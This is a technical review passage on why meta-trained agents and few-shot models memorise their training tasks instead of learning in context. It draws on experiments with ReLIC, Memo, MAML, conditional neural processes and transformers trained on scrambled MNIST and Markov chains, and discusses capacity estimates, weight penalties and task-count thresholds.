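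Gupta and colleagues made a new training set for *Memo* because, by their count, ReLIC's had only 333 arrangements, an average of nine for each of its 37 houses. Two of them, Karmesh Yadav and Zsolt Kira, had also worked on ReLIC. The validation set, which both projects share, has the same ratio, with 108 arrangements for 12 houses. *Memo*'s training set has 300 arrangements for each of the same 37 houses, or 11,100 in total.

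ReLIC also puts fewer objects in each house, about 30 at most, partly to reduce the risk of overfitting. According to the paper, an agent could often succeed by guessing in the older data, since a cluttered room with many surfaces was likely to contain some copy of the target. Unlike memorisation, guessing carries over to new houses, but it weakens the incentive to remember where objects are. Suppose a house has 100 receptacles and the agent checks them in random order. It needs 50.5 checks on average to find the target if there is one copy and 33.7 if there are two, so a second copy reduces the number of checks the agent could save by knowing a copy's location by about a third.

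### An estimate of storage and exposure

ReLIC's object arrangements may have been hard to memorise because there were too many to store, because the agent saw each one too rarely, or because it could not tell which one it was in. A rough calculation helps distinguish between these explanations.

If a house has 100 receptacles, recording which one holds a given object takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so an arrangement of 30 objects takes about 200 bits. The figure of 100 receptacles is probably high, since the simulated homes in *Housekeep* have between 19 and 78, but the result changes little with 50 receptacles, which would give 169 bits. With 100 receptacles and the average of 22 objects that Elawady and colleagues report, an arrangement would take 146 bits. At 200 bits each, ReLIC's 333 arrangements take about 66,000 bits and Memo's 11,100 take about 2.2 million.

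To estimate how much a network can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) trained transformers on random strings, which can only be memorised. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. One network with four layers and a width of 256, the same as the ReLIC and Memo policies, stored 13.6 million bits in 3.7 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, ReLIC's 4.5 million parameters would hold about 16 million bits.

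Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of two to four bits per parameter from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 for small transformers trained on random labels. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a network of ReLIC's size could store about 3.5 million bits.

A billion training steps make about 244,000 trials of 4,096 steps each. To estimate exposure, the table divides these trials evenly among the arrangements. Both policies are assumed to have 4.5 million parameters.

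| Estimate | ReLIC's training set | Memo's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements per house | 9 | 300 |
| Arrangements in total | 333 | 11,100 |
| Storage needed | about 66,000 bits | about 2.2 million bits |
| Share of capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.4% | 14% |
| Share of capacity at 0.78 bits per parameter | 2% | 63% |
| Visits to each arrangement in a billion steps | about 730 | about 22 |
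| Searches per object type in each arrangement | at least 290 | at least 9 |

Many of the reported results come from shorter training. ReLIC's rise from 23% to 43% came after 500 million steps of training, or about 370 visits per arrangement. Gupta and colleagues' standard runs lasted 700 million steps, or about 15 visits per arrangement.

Limited storage seems a weak explanation for either agent, and for ReLIC it can almost be ruled out. By the middle estimates, ReLIC's network could have stored every object's position in all 333 arrangements more than a hundred times over. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised text until they were full and only then began to learn general patterns. If house navigation has a similar threshold, ReLIC should have been far below it. So the finite-capacity hypothesis, which OpenAI's researchers proposed for a robot hand, needs a further assumption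 about how much of the network is available for storage to fit this case.

ReLIC's usable capacity may be lower than these figures suggest. Morris and colleagues' networks were given the correct answer at every position in every string, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to work out from its reward what it should have done. ReLIC's network also has to use its parameters for steering, interpreting images and reading its own history. Its training also used depth dropout, which randomly skips layers and tends to discourage memorisation. Even so, 66,000 bits would fit unless the usable capacity were more than 50 times smaller than the lowest measurement.

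Limited exposure could explain more in Memo's case. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, summarising earlier experiments, notes that the number of facts a network stores depends on how often it sees them in training as well as on its size. Twenty-two visits, with perhaps nine searches for each type of object, is not much for learning a location from reward. But the reward for getting closer to the target gives the agent feedback at every step, so it learns more from each visit than it would from success and failure alone. Limited exposure can't explain ReLIC's result, because its agent had hundreds of opportunities to look for each type of object in each arrangement and still learned to use its context.

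ReLIC's success over time is also evidence against the idea that growing familiarity with the arrangements erodes the incentive to learn in context. By 157 million steps, when the curve was still flat, the agent had visited each arrangement about 115 times. By 367 million steps, it had visited each about 270 times, and its use of context was improving. If familiarity had been eroding the incentive, the improvement within a trial should have shrunk over this period.

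### Recognising the arrangement

At the start of a trial, ReLIC can recognise which of the 37 houses it is in, but it can't tell from the building which of the nine object arrangements is present. Suppose it has memorised all nine, and each puts the bowl in a different place. An agent that ignores its history then has to check five places on average to find the bowl, while one that has identified the arrangement from objects seen in earlier episodes can go straight to it. So even perfect memorisation would leave ReLIC with a reason to use its context, because its task corresponds to the key search with $k=9$ instead of $k=1$.

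This incentive alone would favour task identification. With nine arrangements per house, the positions of one or two objects would often be enough to identify the arrangement, and the agent could recall the rest from its weights. But ReLIC gained 20 points in houses it had never seen, where stored arrangements are no help, so it must have learned something more general, such as searching its history for where it last saw the target.

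The agents may have learned to look up earlier sightings, rather than memorise arrangements, because they got more practice at it. Looking up an earlier sighting works in every arrangement of every house, so all 244,000 trials help to train it. A memorised arrangement is useful only when that arrangement comes up, which is once in 333 trials for ReLIC and once in 11,100 for Memo. The agent can also use lookup as soon as it can recognise objects and find its way, without first learning dozens of locations. This would explain why so few arrangements were enough, but neither project tested it.

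Comparing the two projects suggests that training on 300 object arrangements per house instead of nine makes little difference to the success rate an agent can reach. Gupta and colleagues' full-history transformer is essentially ReLIC trained on more arrangements of the same houses, with the same validation set. It averaged 7.5 points less than their own agent, which levelled off at about 60% success, so its best success rate was probably somewhere in the fifties. The original ReLIC, trained on 333 arrangements for a billion steps, exceeded 55%. The comparison is weak evidence, since Gupta and colleagues also changed the number of objects, the penalty per step, the learning rate and the batch size, and trained for fewer steps in most runs.

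If nine arrangements per house are already plenty, it would be more informative to try fewer. The same agent could be trained with one, two, four and nine arrangements per house, then tested in the training arrangements, in new arrangements of the training houses, and in new houses. The second test would show how much of the remaining failure in new houses is due to the unfamiliar floor plans. An agent that had learned only to identify its nine arrangements would improve only in the training arrangements.

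A second experiment could test the effect of recognition separately from those of storage and exposure. Memo's 11,100 arrangements are spread across 37 houses. A designer could instead build 11,100 different houses, each with one permanent arrangement. The object positions would still take 2.2 million bits to store, and the agent would still visit each arrangement about 22 times in a billion steps, although it would have many more floor plans to learn. Once the agent had learned the object positions, it could recall them by recognising the house, and it would have no further use for its context during training. This would happen even though the new training set would be more diverse by most ordinary measures.

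## Few-shot prediction when the input reveals the task

Supervised learning, where a model trains on correct answers instead of rewards, has a simple version of that second experiment. In few-shot prediction, the model gets a handful of labelled examples from a task and has to label further inputs from the same task, called queries. The examples come with the query, so the model doesn't have to explore to get them. In 2019, Yin and colleagues used this setting to study models that ignore their examples because the query alone reveals enough about the task.

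The experiments tested two kinds of learner. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) finds starting weights that a few steps of ordinary training on a task's examples can turn into a good model for that task. A conditional neural process (CNP) keeps its weights fixed, condenses the examples into a list of numbers, and passes this list to a predictor along with the query. Only the CNP learns in context in the strict sense, so it is more similar to RL² than MAML is.

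### Complete memorisation

By Yin and colleagues' definition, a model has completely memorised its training tasks when

$$I(\hat{y}^*;\,\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,\theta)=0$$

Here $x^*$ is the query, $\hat{y}^*$ is the label the model predicts for it, $\mathcal{D}$ is the task's set of labelled examples, and $\theta$ is the trained weights. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and the vertical bar means "given". Someone who knows the query and the weights would therefore learn nothing more about the prediction from the examples. Replacing them with examples from another task would not change the prediction. Run and Ding's test for agents checks for the same kind of dependence by pairing the same observation with a different context.

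A value of zero is harmless if the examples add no information about the label beyond what the input gives. If a note on the door of a house says which room the key is in, an agent loses nothing by ignoring its experience. A problem arises when the examples carry much more information about the true label than the model uses, as the memoriser's experience does in a new house.

Complete memorisation also differs from ordinary overfitting. A model that has memorised its tasks can still label new inputs from those tasks correctly, because it has stored a function for each task and not just individual labels. The usual check for overfitting, holding back some data from every training task, would therefore not reveal the problem, which appears only when the model is tested on new tasks.

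### Sine curves and rotated objects

In the simplest experiment, each task was a sine curve with its own amplitude, and the model had to predict other points on the curve from a few known points. MAML and the CNP both learned this easily when the input was only a horizontal position. Yin and colleagues then added a code to the input identifying which of 20 training amplitudes the curve had, and both models stopped relying on the known points.

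At test time the amplitude could be any value in the range, and the code was random. The CNP predicted curves whose height followed the code, even though the examples were enough to work out the correct height. This is a harsh test, since the code had been perfectly reliable in training. MAML did somewhat better because it still trains on the examples at test time, but it adapted slowly from a poor starting point.

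The second experiment used objects such as sofas and aeroplanes, rendered at random angles on a table. The model had to predict from a greyscale picture how far the object had turned from a reference position, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each object had its own reference position, which the model could infer for an unfamiliar object only by using the 15 labelled examples in each task.

With only 50 training objects, a network could recognise each one and recall its reference position. On 15 new objects, the CNP's mean squared error was 8.48. If the angles are evenly spread, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3, so the CNP was getting essentially nothing from its examples.

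Some training runs on the pose task ended in memorisation and others in a model that used the examples, depending on the learning rate and on chance. The memorising runs had lower training error, probably because a stored reference position is exact, while one inferred from 15 pictures is an estimate. Choosing the run with the best training score would therefore have selected a memoriser. Memorising also gives the better training score in the key search.

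### Fixed and shuffled labels

Most few-shot classification benchmarks shuffle the labels between tasks, which makes the tasks mutually exclusive. With five classes, all five labels are then equally likely given the image alone, so the model has to get the 2.3 bits needed to identify the label from the examples.

Yin and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They gave each of 1,200 training characters a label from 1 to 20 that stayed the same in every task. Each task contained 20 characters, with one labelled drawing of each, and the model had to label other drawings of the same characters. On new characters, a model trained with MAML was 7.8% accurate, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. On the training characters, it was 99.2% accurate before it had used the labelled drawings.

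*Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) explains how this happens by dividing MAML's training into four steps. The model starts from the shared weights, adjusts them using the examples, predicts the queries, and updates the shared weights according to the query error. If the shared weights already predict the queries, the error is low whether or not the adjustment helps, so training gets almost no signal for improving the adjustment.

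Each task in this experiment drew one character for each of 20 labels. Each label had 60 possible characters, so there were $60^{20}$ possible tasks, or more than $10^{35}$. But a model can solve them all by storing just 1,200 labels, one for each character, which takes about 5,200 bits. When tasks share parts that always have the same answers, they are much easier to memorise than the number of tasks suggests.

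Fixed labels do not always cause failure. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang trained MAML on Omniglot tasks with five characters each and got 98.1% on new characters with fixed labels, against 98.7% with shuffled ones. They attributed the strong fixed-label result to the amount of training data. They also checked the model on validation tasks every 1,000 steps and kept the best version, which may have mattered as much. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) found that MAML's validation accuracy on fixed-label Omniglot rose at first and then declined as it memorised the training characters, so stopping at the peak would have hidden much of the problem.

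On Mini-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs with 64 training classes, Rajendran and colleagues separated the effect of conflicting labels from that of variety. They compared three ways of making five-class tasks for MAML:

| Training tasks | Distinct tasks (estimate) | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of classes, fixed labels | 12 | 30.2% |
| Same groups, labels shuffled | 1,440 | 42.7% |
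| Classes regrouped at random, labels shuffled | 915 million | 46.0% |

Shuffling the labels within the groups multiplied the number of tasks by 120 and added 12.5 points. Regrouping the classes multiplied the number of tasks by about another 600,000 and added 3.3 points. For MAML, making the label unpredictable from the picture alone mattered far more than adding new combinations of classes.

Variety had an effect of its own. Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks label a query by comparing it with the examples, so the order of the labels doesn't affect them. Shuffling within groups left their accuracy unchanged, while regrouping raised it by 4.7 and 6.0 points.

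MAML's runs with fixed labels also failed in different ways depending on the random seed. One run memorised the labels. Another used the examples in its training tasks but could not use those in new tasks, a failure that Rajendran and colleagues call learner overfitting. An agent that had learned only task identification would show the same pattern as the second run.

### Penalising information in the weights

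Yin and colleagues wanted a remedy for cases where designers can't shuffle the answers. They aimed to increase $I(\hat{y}^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,\theta)$, the information that the prediction shares with the examples, given the query and the weights. Calculating this is impractical because it requires averaging the model's predictions over all the example sets that might accompany a query. They instead limited how much information the prediction can draw from the query and the weights, so that the model has to use the examples to reach a low training error.

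One version of the remedy limits how much information the network can use from the query. The network converts the query into a noisy code, and training adds a penalty that grows with the amount of information in the code. This sometimes failed in the pose task, depending on the learning rate. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network learned to compute the answer from the query first and encode only the answer. The penalty for this is small because an answer can contain very little information (one of 20 labels takes 4.3 bits).

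Penalising the weights closes this loophole, because a function that recognises 50 objects and recalls their reference positions is complicated even if its output is short. In this version, each penalised weight is a random draw from a bell curve whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are learned. Training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss}+\beta\sum_{j}\tfrac12\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

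where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ adds no penalty, but it is pure noise and can't store anything. Holding a weight near 1 with $\sigma=0.1$ adds 2.3 nats, which equals 3.3 bits, as much as it takes to record which of ten rooms holds a key.

The penalty applies only to weights that don't adapt to the examples. In the CNP, it covers the encoder that turns pictures into codes, but not the layers that combine those codes with the example labels. In the sine task, the penalty pushed the weights attached to the amplitude code close to zero, so the model had to infer the amplitude from the examples.

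| Experiment | Learner | Without penalty | With penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, squared error | CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Pose, squared error | MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, one example each | MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five classes, one example each | MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |

The penalty's effect depends heavily on which weights it covers. Weight decay, a standard method that shrinks all the weights, reduced the CNP's pose error only to 6.86. Bayes by Backprop, another standard method, uses the same kind of noisy weights and penalty throughout the network, and its error was 7.73. Both methods restrict the part of the network that learns from examples as well as the part that memorises.

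If the penalty is too strong (a large $\beta$), the network can't store how to read a picture, and the test error rises again. Pan and colleagues found that intermediate strengths also worked best for a different method, which rewards a model for responding differently to different tasks' examples. They tried it on a recurrent network that reads labelled examples one after another, much as RL² reads its history. With five Omniglot characters and fixed labels, the method raised accuracy from 23% to 59%, compared with 45% for the same network trained on shuffled labels. With ten characters, the method reached only 26%, while shuffling reached 32%.

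Some of the gains from penalising weights are less impressive than they look. On Mini-ImageNet, choosing the most similar example picture gives 41.1%, close to the regularised model's 43.6%. In the pose task, a squared error of 2.26 corresponds to a typical error of about 54 degrees. Rajendran and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the 2.26 figure, even with the published code and settings Yin's team suggested. They found that the original MAML baseline used too much weight decay, and that without it the baseline's error fell from 5.39 to 3.74.

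### Adding randomness that the examples resolve

Rajendran and colleagues instead changed the training tasks, a method they call meta-augmentation. In the pose task, they picked a random shift $\epsilon$ for each task and added it to every label in both the examples and the queries. This is much like giving a familiar sofa a new reference position, and the model will also face a new reference position when it is given an unfamiliar object.

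If the shifted label still determines which shift was used, given the picture and its original label, then the uncertainty about the label grows by exactly the uncertainty in the shift:

$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\epsilon)$$

With four equally likely shifts, $H(\epsilon)$ is 2 bits, so the model has to extract at least 2 bits from the examples to predict as well as before. Adding such shifts to MAML without weight decay reduced the pose error from 3.74 to 2.34, about as low as Yin and colleagues' best result.

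More randomness was not always better. Shifts drawn from a continuous range narrowed the gap between training and test error, but partly by making the model worse at its training tasks. Plain MAML did best with two possible shifts, and the version with noisy weights did best with four. *Set-based Meta-Interpolation for Few-Task Meta-Learning* (2022) creates conflict differently, by blending the examples of different tasks while leaving the queries unchanged.

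*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) uses a task with adjustable conflict between memorised labels and the context. A fixed set of points has permanent labels of +1 or −1, but each label flips with probability $\epsilon$ when it appears in the context, and the model must report the label shown there. A model that has memorised the permanent labels is right $1-\epsilon$ of the time without using the context. Those labels are useless when $\epsilon$ is 50%, but if only 1% of labels flip, using the context can add at most one percentage point of accuracy. The incentive to use the context is then small, as it is in the key search when the agent remembers 99% of the houses.

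### What carries over to agents

The argument about mutually exclusive tasks applies to agents too. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider two tasks with a state in common that any good policy is likely to pass through. If the best actions in that state differ between the tasks, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with different memory contents. Their theorem requires the agent's shortfall in each task to be less than

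$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

where $\rho$ is the minimum probability of reaching the state, $\gamma^T$ is the discount on rewards $T$ steps away, the latest step at which the agent is due there, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the value lost by acting wrongly. If the agent is certain to reach the state, the discount is 0.9 and a wrong action costs 1 point, then the limit is 0.45 points.

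*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) includes a simple case, a T-shaped maze in which a cue indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor. An agent without its memory turned the same way in every task and reached the goal only when the cue happened to point that way. Elawady and colleagues created a similar conflict in a house by moving the objects between trials. Yamin and colleagues proved what a successful agent must remember, but their theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent.

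The main difference is that agents have to collect their own examples. A few-shot model receives informative examples even while it ignores them, so it can start using them as soon as memorisation stops helping. An agent that has memorised its houses walks straight to each target and sees little else on the way. Discouraging memorisation would still leave its context uninformative until it learned to explore. The agents that never learned to try the coloured buses had this problem, even though they could not memorise the destinations.

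The penalty on weights is also harder to apply to an agent. A CNP uses separate layers to encode pictures and to combine them with labels. A transformer policy such as ReLIC's uses many of the same weights to interpret the current view and to search the history, so a penalty meant to prevent memorisation could also damage in-context learning.

A recent robot policy uses regularisation for the opposite problem, relying too heavily on the context. In *ICI-VLA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model three recorded demonstrations to imitate. During training, they masked random parts of the correct action sequence so that the model could not simply continue a familiar run of numbers. The policy succeeded 60.4% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. With the same demonstrations but no masking, it succeeded 10.7% of the time, well below the 34.6%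 of a similar policy without demonstrations. Pushing an agent towards its context can therefore make it perform worse if the easiest way to use the context is to copy it.

### Bounds on the number of tasks

Yin and colleagues also proved a bound on how much worse a model can do on new tasks than on its training tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference in average error is no more than

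$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln\big(n(K+1)/\delta\big)}{2}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training tasks, $K$ is the number of queries in each, and $D$ is the total penalty on the weights, measured in nats before multiplying by $\beta$. Results of this type are called PAC-Bayes bounds. Errors here lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 gives no guarantee.

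Going from 50 tasks to 5,000 reduces the term $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ from 0.143 to 0.014. Whether the bound improves as much depends on what the weights store. Storing one object's reference position to the nearest tenth of a turn takes 2.3 nats, so 50 objects take about 115 nats. The table gives the part of the bound that depends on $n$, with $K=15$ and $\delta=0.05$, for a model whose stored information stays at 115 nats and for one that stores another 2.3 nats for each new object.

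| Training tasks | Stored information stays at 115 nats | 2.3 nats stored per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 1.07 |

Adding tasks hardly helps a model that memorises each one, because the information it stores grows as fast as the number of tasks. The other part of the bound depends on $K$ and already exceeds 1 with 15 queries per task, so the bound gives no guarantee for the pose experiment. It is more useful for comparing how the two kinds of model scale.

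The worst case is much less favourable for agents. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) constructs tasks that each correspond to a string of $T$ binary digits. The agent sees the digits one by one, with occasional errors, and the right final action depends on the whole string. Even $2^T$ training tasks, about a million for 20 digits, are not enough to ensure good performance on new ones. If the agent draws that many tasks at random, it misses about 37% of the possible strings, and it cannot infer the right action for those from the strings it has seen. Houses are easier because the same search method works in all of them. Tamar and colleagues propose penalising the policy for committing too strongly to particular actions, which limits how much any single training task can influence it.

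*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) divides the possible loss of reward on new tasks into three parts. The first reflects the difference between training and test tasks, and disappears if both come from the same distribution. The second measures how much the shared weights depend on the particular training tasks, and shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The third measures how much information each adapted policy contains about its own task, and remains even with infinitely many training tasks.

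This last part makes the bound uninformative for agents that adapt substantially. It exceeds the highest possible return once the adapted policy contains more than half a nat (0.72 bits) of information about its task. An agent that has learned which of ten rooms holds the key has 3.3 bits. Liu also derives a bound for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and later face only a narrow part of it. Adding training tasks can worsen that bound if few of them resemble the tasks the agent will face.

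Structure shared between tasks can reduce the number of training tasks needed. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, 2022) estimates the task distribution by spreading some probability around each training task, then trains the policy on tasks drawn from that estimate. The resulting bounds are much better when the tasks differ along only a few underlying dimensions, such as the position of a goal. This smoothing also improved VariBAD, the agent that learned to sweep a grid for a hidden goal.

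## Counting tasks: when sequence models stop memorising and start learning

Generalisation bounds are too loose to predict how many training tasks a model needs before it stops relying on stored answers. An experiment can find the number by training the same network on more and more tasks. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues did this in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), using transformers that classify pictures after seeing labelled examples.

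They could make all the tasks they needed from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. After choosing a number of tasks $K$, they created each task $k$ in three steps:

1. Draw a random matrix $A^{(k)}$. Its entries come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $1/N_x$, where $N_x$ is the number of values in a picture.
2. Draw a random permutation $\rho^{(k)}$ of the ten labels, so that threes might carry the label 8.
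3. Multiply every picture by the matrix and relabel it with the permutation.

A picture $\bar x_i$ with label $\bar y_i$ becomes

$$\left(A^{(k)}\bar x_i,\ \rho^{(k)}(\bar y_i)\right)$$

The multiplication mixes the pixels so thoroughly that the digits are no longer visible, but two threes still tend to resemble each other more than a three resembles a seven. Each task's matrix and permutation stay fixed throughout training. A training sequence consists of 100 pictures from one randomly chosen task, and the transformer predicts each picture's label after seeing the earlier pictures with their correct labels, so it has no examples for the first prediction and 99 for the last.

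Kirsch and colleagues measured learning as the accuracy on the last picture minus the accuracy on the first. A difference of zero could mean that the network was right from the start or wrong throughout. They therefore compared training tasks with new tasks made from the same digits, and with new tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

### Three phases

As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer's behaviour changed twice:

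| Phase | On training tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accurate from the first picture, no improvement | No improvement |
| Task identification | Improves with more examples | No improvement |
| General learning | Improves with more examples | Improves, even on clothing pictures |

Shuffled labels normally make tasks mutually exclusive, which forces a model to use its examples. But each task's matrix scrambles pictures in its own way, so when there are few tasks, a network can probably recognise the task from a single picture, much as an agent recognises a house by its look, and recall the labels that go with it. With more tasks to tell apart, one picture is no longer enough, and accuracy rises as the examples narrow down the possible tasks.

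General learning required at least 8,192 tasks. To examine the transition, Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller network from 32 random starting points for each number of tasks. Almost every run ended up either memorising its training tasks or learning generally. At about 6,000 tasks, both outcomes occurred under identical settings, and with more tasks, every run learned generally.

The general solution had the lower training loss at that point, because storing every task had become increasingly hard for a network of fixed size. In Yin and colleagues' pose experiment, memorising had the lower training loss, because a network could easily store the answers for 50 objects.

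In another experiment with far more tasks, a transformer trained only on scrambled digits learned a method that outperformed ordinary gradient descent. After 99 examples, the transformer reached 73.7% accuracy on new digit tasks and 62.2% on clothing, while gradient descent reached 70.3% and 50.8%.

### The two effects of model size

Kirsch and colleagues also trained a simpler network that receives one picture at a time and no labelled examples. It can only recognise a task from the picture and recall its labels. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, which agrees with the finding that networks store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

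A larger transformer can likewise store more tasks, so it should take more tasks before memorising fails. But the small transformers did not learn to generalise even with many tasks. Once the network was large enough and trained on enough tasks, it could suddenly fit a seemingly unlimited number, including new ones. So shrinking a network to stop it memorising may also leave it unable to learn from examples.

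Across several architectures, the amount of working memory a network had available when making a prediction was a much better guide to how well it learned from examples than its number of parameters. In a recurrent network this memory is the hidden state, while in a transformer it grows with the number of layers and the length of the history. One recurrent network reached only 25.4% on new digit tasks. Too little working memory could therefore be one reason why the recurrent agent that Elawady and colleagues tested in houses had a flat curve, even if memorisation played no part.

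### Too many tasks can also delay learning

When Kirsch and colleagues trained on 65,536 clothing tasks, the training loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network picked up small biases in its training data and got slightly worse on new tasks. More tasks lengthened the plateau, while larger batches shortened it, probably by reducing the noise in each weight update. After 50,000 steps, some networks had memorised their training tasks, some had learned to generalise and some were still stuck. Networks learned to generalise only when the batches were large enough and the number of tasks was neither too small nor too large.

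A researcher who sees no in-context learning cannot therefore assume that the training tasks were too few.

Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by making part of the training easier to memorise. Instead of shuffling the labels independently every time, they used one fixed permutation for a fraction of each batch. The network then went smoothly from memorising that permutation to learning in general. They trained the transformer that reached 73.7% this way, with a 90% share of fixed labels. A large share of partly predictable tasks helped this network get started, whereas a large share of remembered houses in the key search weakens the incentive to use context. If agents behave similarly to this network, it would be wrong to require that nothing in the training set can be memorised.

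### A race between two circuits

A threshold in the number of tasks could arise because the network runs out of room to store them, or because it learns the general method before it has had time to store them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of both causes, at very different numbers of tasks.

Their tasks were Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each chain had ten symbols and its own table of 100 transition probabilities. They drew a fixed set of $K$ chains and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from these chains.

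A network can predict well in two ways. It can count which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or it can work out which of the $K$ training chains it is seeing and recall that chain's table. Gibson and colleagues call the second method memorisation, but here it counts as task identification because the network needs the context to recognise the chain. One symbol reveals very little about which chain produced it, so the network never goes through a phase in which it answers correctly from the start.

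Below a first threshold, $K_1^*\approx 94$ chains, the network learned to identify chains and never acquired the general counting method. Above it, the counting method appeared first. The same network could eventually store many more than 94 chains, so limited capacity cannot explain the threshold. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to how quickly the two circuits form. The counting circuit takes about the same training time to form however many chains there are, while storing the chains takes longer as their number grows. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and therefore larger updates, so a small lead can decide the outcome.

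They tested this explanation in two ways:

- Slowing the learning of the counting circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled $K_1^*$.
- Giving the network the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised $K_1^*$ about tenfold.

Close to the threshold, chance affects whether the counting circuit forms. In 64 runs with 94 chains, it either formed fairly early or did not form within 50,000 steps. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), an earlier version of the race account, found similar variation in a classification task. Most runs acquired in-context learning at about the same time, but some took far longer. In a simplified model, the delay depended exponentially on one of the starting weights.

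A race between memorising and learning in context could explain why ReLIC learned to look up earlier sightings even though its network had ample room to store the object arrangements it trained on. The result with chain identities suggests that designers might need many more houses to get this behaviour if each house had one permanent arrangement, which the agent could recall by recognising the house.

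### When in-context learning is temporary

With a number of chains above 94 but below a second threshold, $K_2^*$, Gibson and colleagues' network first learned to count and later switched to identifying chains. Its training loss kept improving, but it became worse at predicting new chains. The period before the switch grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^2}$$

which becomes infinite at the threshold. Fitting this formula gave $K_2^*\approx 7{,}000$. By this formula, the general method would last 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Both this estimate and another of about 5,000, from the shrinking share of chains that the network memorised, are extrapolations. A network that still counts at the end of a run might switch later.

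The second threshold probably does reflect limited capacity. In a simplified version of the identifying circuit, the bottleneck was the part that turns a summary of the context into predictions. Removing one hidden layer from that part reduced the threshold tenfold. Kirsch and colleagues' transition looks more like this capacity limit than like the race at 94 chains, because their general solution already had the lower training loss.

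*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports a similar temporary phase in a transformer that classified handwritten characters whose labels never changed. An earlier study with the same data had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, but these runs lasted up to 50 million steps, long enough for it to fade. It faded more slowly with more classes. With the total number of pictures fixed at 256,000, the network kept the ability better with 12,800 classes of 20 pictures than with 1,600 classes of 160.

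Wider networks also kept in-context learning longer, perhaps because the two methods competed less for space, while depth had no consistent effect. The effect of width is compatible with Gibson and colleagues' finding that a wider summary of the context raises the capacity limit. A wide network may lose in-context learning more slowly but still be able to lose it when there are more tasks.

*Dual Process Learning* (2024) found a similar change in the MultiBERTs, a family of language models. Early in training, the models could infer the part of speech of a meaningless word from its position in a sentence. Later this ability declined, and the models relied more on what they had stored about each word.

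### A theory of when the switch comes

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing of both changes from the data alone. In its model, each of $D$ topics is a fixed list of probabilities for the $V$ words in a vocabulary. A document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from one randomly chosen topic, and the network has to predict each next word.

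For a topic it has never met, the best prediction for word $a$ after $t$ words is

$$\frac{C_a+1}{t+V}$$

where $C_a$ is the number of times $a$ has occurred so far. This in-context rule works equally well for old and new topics. If the network knows the $D$ training topics, it can do better on them by working out which one produced the document and using its stored probabilities. This specialised rule is another case of task identification. Its advantage is speed, because recognising one of $D$ known topics takes a number of words proportional to $\log D$, whereas estimating a new topic from scratch takes many more.

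Learning the in-context rule means estimating about $V^2$ weights, however many topics there are. Learning the specialised rule means estimating about $DV$ probabilities. The numbers of training documents at which the two rules become available are roughly

$$N_{\text{context}}=\frac{V^2}{2TG},\qquad N_{\text{special}}=\frac{DV}{T}$$

where $G$ is the average reduction in loss, in nats per word, from using the in-context rule instead of guessing uniformly. For a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, $G$ is about 0.23, which gives these values:

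| Topics | Documents needed for the in-context rule | Documents needed for the specialised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 | 8 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 |
| 8,192 | 17 | 2,048 |

With 32 topics, the network has enough data to specialise before it has enough to learn the in-context rule. The two amounts of data are equal at about 70 topics. Well above that, the network uses the in-context rule for a period before it specialises, and this period lengthens in proportion to the number of topics. One-layer transformers closely matched both predictions without any fitted parameters.

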